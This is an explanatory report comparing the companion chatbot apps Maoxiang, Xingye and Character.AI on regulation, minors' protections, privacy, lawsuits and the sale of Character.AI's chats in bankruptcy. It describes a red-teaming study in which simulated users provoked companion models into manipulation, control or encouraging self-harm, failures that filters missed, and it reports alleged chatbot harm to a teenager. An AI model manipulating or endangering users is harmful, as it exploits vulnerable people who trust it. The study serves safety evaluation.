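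In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted two developers of the app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit, because its characters had sexual conversations with users. They appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026, so the first verdict may no longer stand. If it does, developers can go to prison for text that a model wrote in a private chat. That risk would help explain why companies accept crude filters that also block innocent conversations.

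The CAC added to the pressure in July 2026 with a campaign planned to last four months. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) reports that the second stage covered minor modes. Officials were to examine how apps verify users who enter or leave these modes, and whether the modes still contain features that encourage compulsive spending.

Journalists who tested Maoxiang have criticised it by name, but a Chinese-language news search pairing the app's name with the words for a summons and a public notice (通报) found no regulatory action against it. This does not establish a clean record, because it was a single search, it did not cover consumer associations, and regulators do not announce all their actions. The local regulator in Hangzhou, for example, described its action against EchoMe in a reply to reporters.

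### What happens to intimate conversations

Maoxiang's privacy policy of December 2025 allowed ByteDance to use users' messages to characters to train and improve its models, and to use personal data for marketing. Of the six platforms, only Maoxiang and Replika mentioned collecting data on users' faces and head movements. ByteDance promised in the policy to encrypt data and to keep sensitive data in separate encrypted storage. Encryption guards against theft but does not limit what ByteDance itself may do with the data.

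Maoxiang users could opt out of having their data used for training, either through a switch in the settings or by contacting the company. Zhumengdao allowed this only by request, Grok offered only a switch, and the other three platforms had no way to opt out.

Opting out of training usually affects only future data. Suppose a woman tells a character about her divorce in January and turns training off in June. Her later conversations stay out of new training data, but neither opting out nor deleting the January chat changes a model already trained on it. Zhan and colleagues add that people consent at registration, before they have any attachment to a character, and may reveal far more as they grow more attached.

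They also argue that the permanent rights platforms claim over users' content cancel the opt-outs. That conclusion is too strong without a closer reading of each contract, because a specific promise not to train on users' text could still bind a company that has a licence to use it. The conflict does leave users unsure which clause would prevail. ByteDance has updated Maoxiang's privacy policy since the study, so its terms on training may have changed.

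## How Maoxiang compares with Xingye and Character.AI

Like Maoxiang, Xingye and Character.AI offer a library of characters, tools for making new ones, and open-ended conversation. The clearest difference is that Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in late 2025, while Maoxiang and Xingye put those users in a restricted mode. The regulator leads oversight in China, while in the United States most of the pressure has come from parents' lawsuits and state attorneys general.

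No known study has tested characters on all three apps with the same prompts, so the comparison below covers the apps' rules rather than their characters' behavior.

### Owners, users and money

MiniMax, an AI developer based in Shanghai, withdrew its first companion app, Glow, from app stores in April 2023 and later that year released Talkie for users abroad and Xingye for users in China. MiniMax has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so it has to publish accounts and disclose serious legal risks. ByteDance is privately held and publishes no accounts for Maoxiang.

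Xingye and Talkie together have 20.05 million monthly users, according to a July 2026 column in 虎嗅网. That is several times any estimate of Maoxiang's total, but it includes Talkie's overseas users, and the column does not give separate figures for the two apps. In China, Xingye's monthly iOS downloads fell 81 percent, from 4.86 million to 930,000, while Maoxiang's fell 77 percent.

Companion apps earn little per user. According to the same column, the average paying user of Xingye or Talkie spends $5, compared with $56 for Hailuo, MiniMax's video generator. Character.AI took in about $30 million in 2025 from 20 million monthly users, or $1.50 each. Maoxiang may do at least as well. Sensor Tower's estimate of its total iOS purchases implies at least $8 million a year, or about $1.60 per monthly user even if the app has 5 million monthly users. But the column's figure for Maoxiang's revenue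 in the year to May 2026 is only $2.27 million, which is hard to reconcile with Sensor Tower's estimate.

ByteDance and MiniMax have other products to make up for such low revenue. Character.AI had only one product, and it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or about $100 million a year, more than three times its 2025 revenue. Those losses presumably include legal fees, so they do not show how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy.

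### What each app does about minors

| | Maoxiang | Xingye | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | ByteDance | MiniMax | Character Technologies, bankrupt; buyer chosen, sale awaiting court approval |
| Monthly users | Roughly 1 to 5 million | 20.05 million, including Talkie | About 20 million |
| Open-ended chat | Adults; minors at most a few tutors | Adults; minors with fewer characters | Adults only |
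| Age checks | Phone code and a pop-up in July 2026; probably an identity check by August | Guardian's details for minor mode; checks on self-declared adults unclear | Age estimated by software, with outside identity checks |
| Other limits on minors | No spending, posting or creating | Closed from 22:00 to 06:00 | Can still make stories and videos with characters |
| Response to a crisis | Legal duty to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Same legal duty | Refers users to support and mental health resources |
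| Main outside checks | CAC and app stores | CAC and app stores; foreign law for Talkie | Courts, state attorneys general, Federal Trade Commission |

According to press reports from July 2026, Xingye's minor mode asks for a guardian's details, offers fewer characters and closes overnight. The overnight closure addresses late-night use, which a two-hour reminder does not, because a user can dismiss the reminder and carry on. Asking for a guardian's details is a weaker protection unless the app then contacts the guardian, because a child can enter a friend's number.

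Closing at night also gives teenagers another reason to pose as adults. The pupil 羊城派 interviewed, who had three adult accounts on an app the newspaper does not name, pointed out that adult mode had no time limit. Adult mode mostly suggested romances to her, while minor mode suggested friendships. She had been using the app for two years and nine months.

Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours in the meantime. The company called the steps "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The policy is broader than the ban in China's Interim Measures, which covers virtual partners and relatives. Even a 16-year-old who used a character only to practise French lost access to open-ended chat. But Character.AI no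 longer had to judge whether a teenager's conversation with a friendly character was turning into a romance. Maoxiang's minor mode failed at this kind of judgement when a reporter asked a character to be their father.

To find minors who claimed to be adults, Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside services such as Persona, which can check an identity document. Users whom the software takes for children would have to prove they are adults. Age estimation can miss teenagers who write like adults and send adults who write about school to an identity check. In July 2026, Maoxiang only showed a closable warning to a user who claimed to be 13.

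Character.AI and Chinese providers differ more in how they handle a crisis than in their age rules. Earlier in 2026 Character.AI outlined measures to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm towards help, and to monitor conversations more closely. Chinese providers must also contact someone the user knows. A phone call to a parent could save a life when a user ignores a helpline number. It could also expose a teenager who confided in a character because of trouble at home, and users who know about the rule may stop confiding.

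### How the lawsuits against Character.AI ended

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The founders returned to Google in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal.

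Weeks later Megan Garcia, from Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that intense, intimate conversations with the app's characters had caused the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families brought similar cases. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution.

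That ruling suggested that a company could have to defend itself in court over what its characters said, but no jury decided whether Character.AI was liable. The company settled several of the families' suits in January 2026, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The parties did not disclose the amount.

The bankruptcy left it unclear what would happen to users' conversations. According to Hong (2026), *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the company held private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also included internal risk scores for users it had flagged. Character.AI had ended chats for teenagers, but their old chats were still on its servers.

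The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Its proposed contract did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected and asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations. The judge also made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

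Smirks and Pangs won the auction with $24.7 million in cash, up from an opening offer of $10 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Character.AI promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the accounts of under-18 users and the associated data will not go to the buyer. Adults' chats will transfer so that adults can keep using the app. A judge must still approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

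The promise about minors is a real concession to the states, but like a minor mode, it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. If a 14-year-old registered as 21 and the company never found out, the child's chats would transfer with the adults' data.

### Two routes to accountability

The operators of Maoxiang and Xingye have to assess the apps' safety and report to the provincial regulator, and app stores have to check that they have done so. The best argument for this approach is that the regulator can demand changes before anyone has been hurt, without a family having to prove that a chatbot caused a death.

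The drawback is that the public sees very little. A parent choosing between Maoxiang and Xingye can't compare their reports because they aren't published. Vague duties can also lead companies to withdraw more than they have to, as happened with Doubao's characters.

In the United States, Character.AI needed no approval before launch, and adults keep access to a product unless someone shows that it is unlawful. Lawsuits can compensate families and force a company to hand over internal documents, but they are slow. Setzer died in February 2024, and Character.AI did not end open-ended chat for minors until 21 months later. Private settlements also leave other companies without a ruling on what the law requires.

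Bankruptcy weakens the route further. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company is seeking to sell its assets free of claims "to the fullest extent authorized" by bankruptcy law. A family with a claim over past harm would generally have to seek a share of the bankrupt company's remaining money rather than pursue the buyer. The buyer would still have to obey current law.

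State legislatures have begun to set duties before harm occurs. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

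Oregon's SB 1546 also gives users a right to sue. Washington's HB 2225, which the state enforces through its consumer protection law, requires hourly reminders for minors and bars manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. China's restrictions on inducing dependence protect adults too. Both state laws take effect on 1 January 2027, one day after Character.AI expects to complete its sale. The attorneys general are already using laws of this kind, arguing in their court filing that the platform can't be sold without the safeguards these laws require.

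If a 15-year-old registers as an adult on Maoxiang, the Interim Measures require ByteDance to take effective steps to find out the user's age. On a companion app in California, the company's additional duties apply only if it knows the user is a minor, so it has less reason to check. If the app then breaks the rules and the teenager is harmed, the family has a clear way to sue in California, while the Chinese measures rely mainly on the regulator to act. MiniMax may have to comply with both systems because Talkie serves users abroad.

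The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Character.AI and six other companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children. ByteDance and MiniMax were not among them. The inquiry collects information, and any penalty would require a separate case.

### Tests of models and users

To compare what characters say, researchers would have to test the finished apps, as Wei, Zhang and Tyson did in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (2025). Such a test includes the effect of an app's filters and character descriptions. Two studies from 2026 offer less direct evidence because neither tested Maoxiang, Xingye or Character.AI.

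In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models, including one from ByteDance and one from MiniMax. They generated 1,300 situations, each pairing an invented user with a suitable companion. A second model played the user and tried to provoke one of 13 kinds of harm, such as encouraging self-harm or controlling the user. The tested model was not told which kind. A third model judged the conversation, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators.

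| Model | Unsafe after one reply | Unsafe after seven replies | Average over four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18% | 51.06% | 40.63% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 18.45% | 11.54% |
| All ten models | 9.80% | 28.14% | 20.68% |

The failure rates do not show that Maoxiang is less safe than Xingye, because ByteDance has not said that Maoxiang uses this model, and both apps add their own instructions and filters. The simulated users were also trying to cause failures, so the rates do not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

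Of the seven-reply conversations that became unsafe, 84 percent did so only after the first reply, so a reviewer who tries one message per character would miss most of the failures. Automated filters may miss them too, since Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two models built to detect unsafe text, did not correctly label a single case of disregard, control, manipulation or infidelity, even when given the researchers' definitions. A ban on manipulating users is therefore harder to enforce with such filters than a ban on obscene words.

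In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied users instead. They interviewed 16 users of role-play apps, then built an imitation of Character.AI, with characters modelled on 500 popular ones and replies generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They recruited 102 adults who had used such apps before to talk to the characters for seven days and then stop for seven. Participants reported their mood during the chats and completed a depression questionnaire at the start, middle and end.

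Participants who began with few signs of depression, loneliness or social anxiety stayed relatively stable. The more vulnerable groups felt better while chatting, but their moods fluctuated more, and some had worse symptoms of depression after the week without the app. Since everyone used the characters and then stopped, the study can't separate the effects of the conversations from those of losing them, or from changes that would have happened anyway. Deng and colleagues recommend protections based on vulnerability as well as age. The participants were all adults, so neither a minor mode nor Character.AI's ban on under-18s would have covered them.
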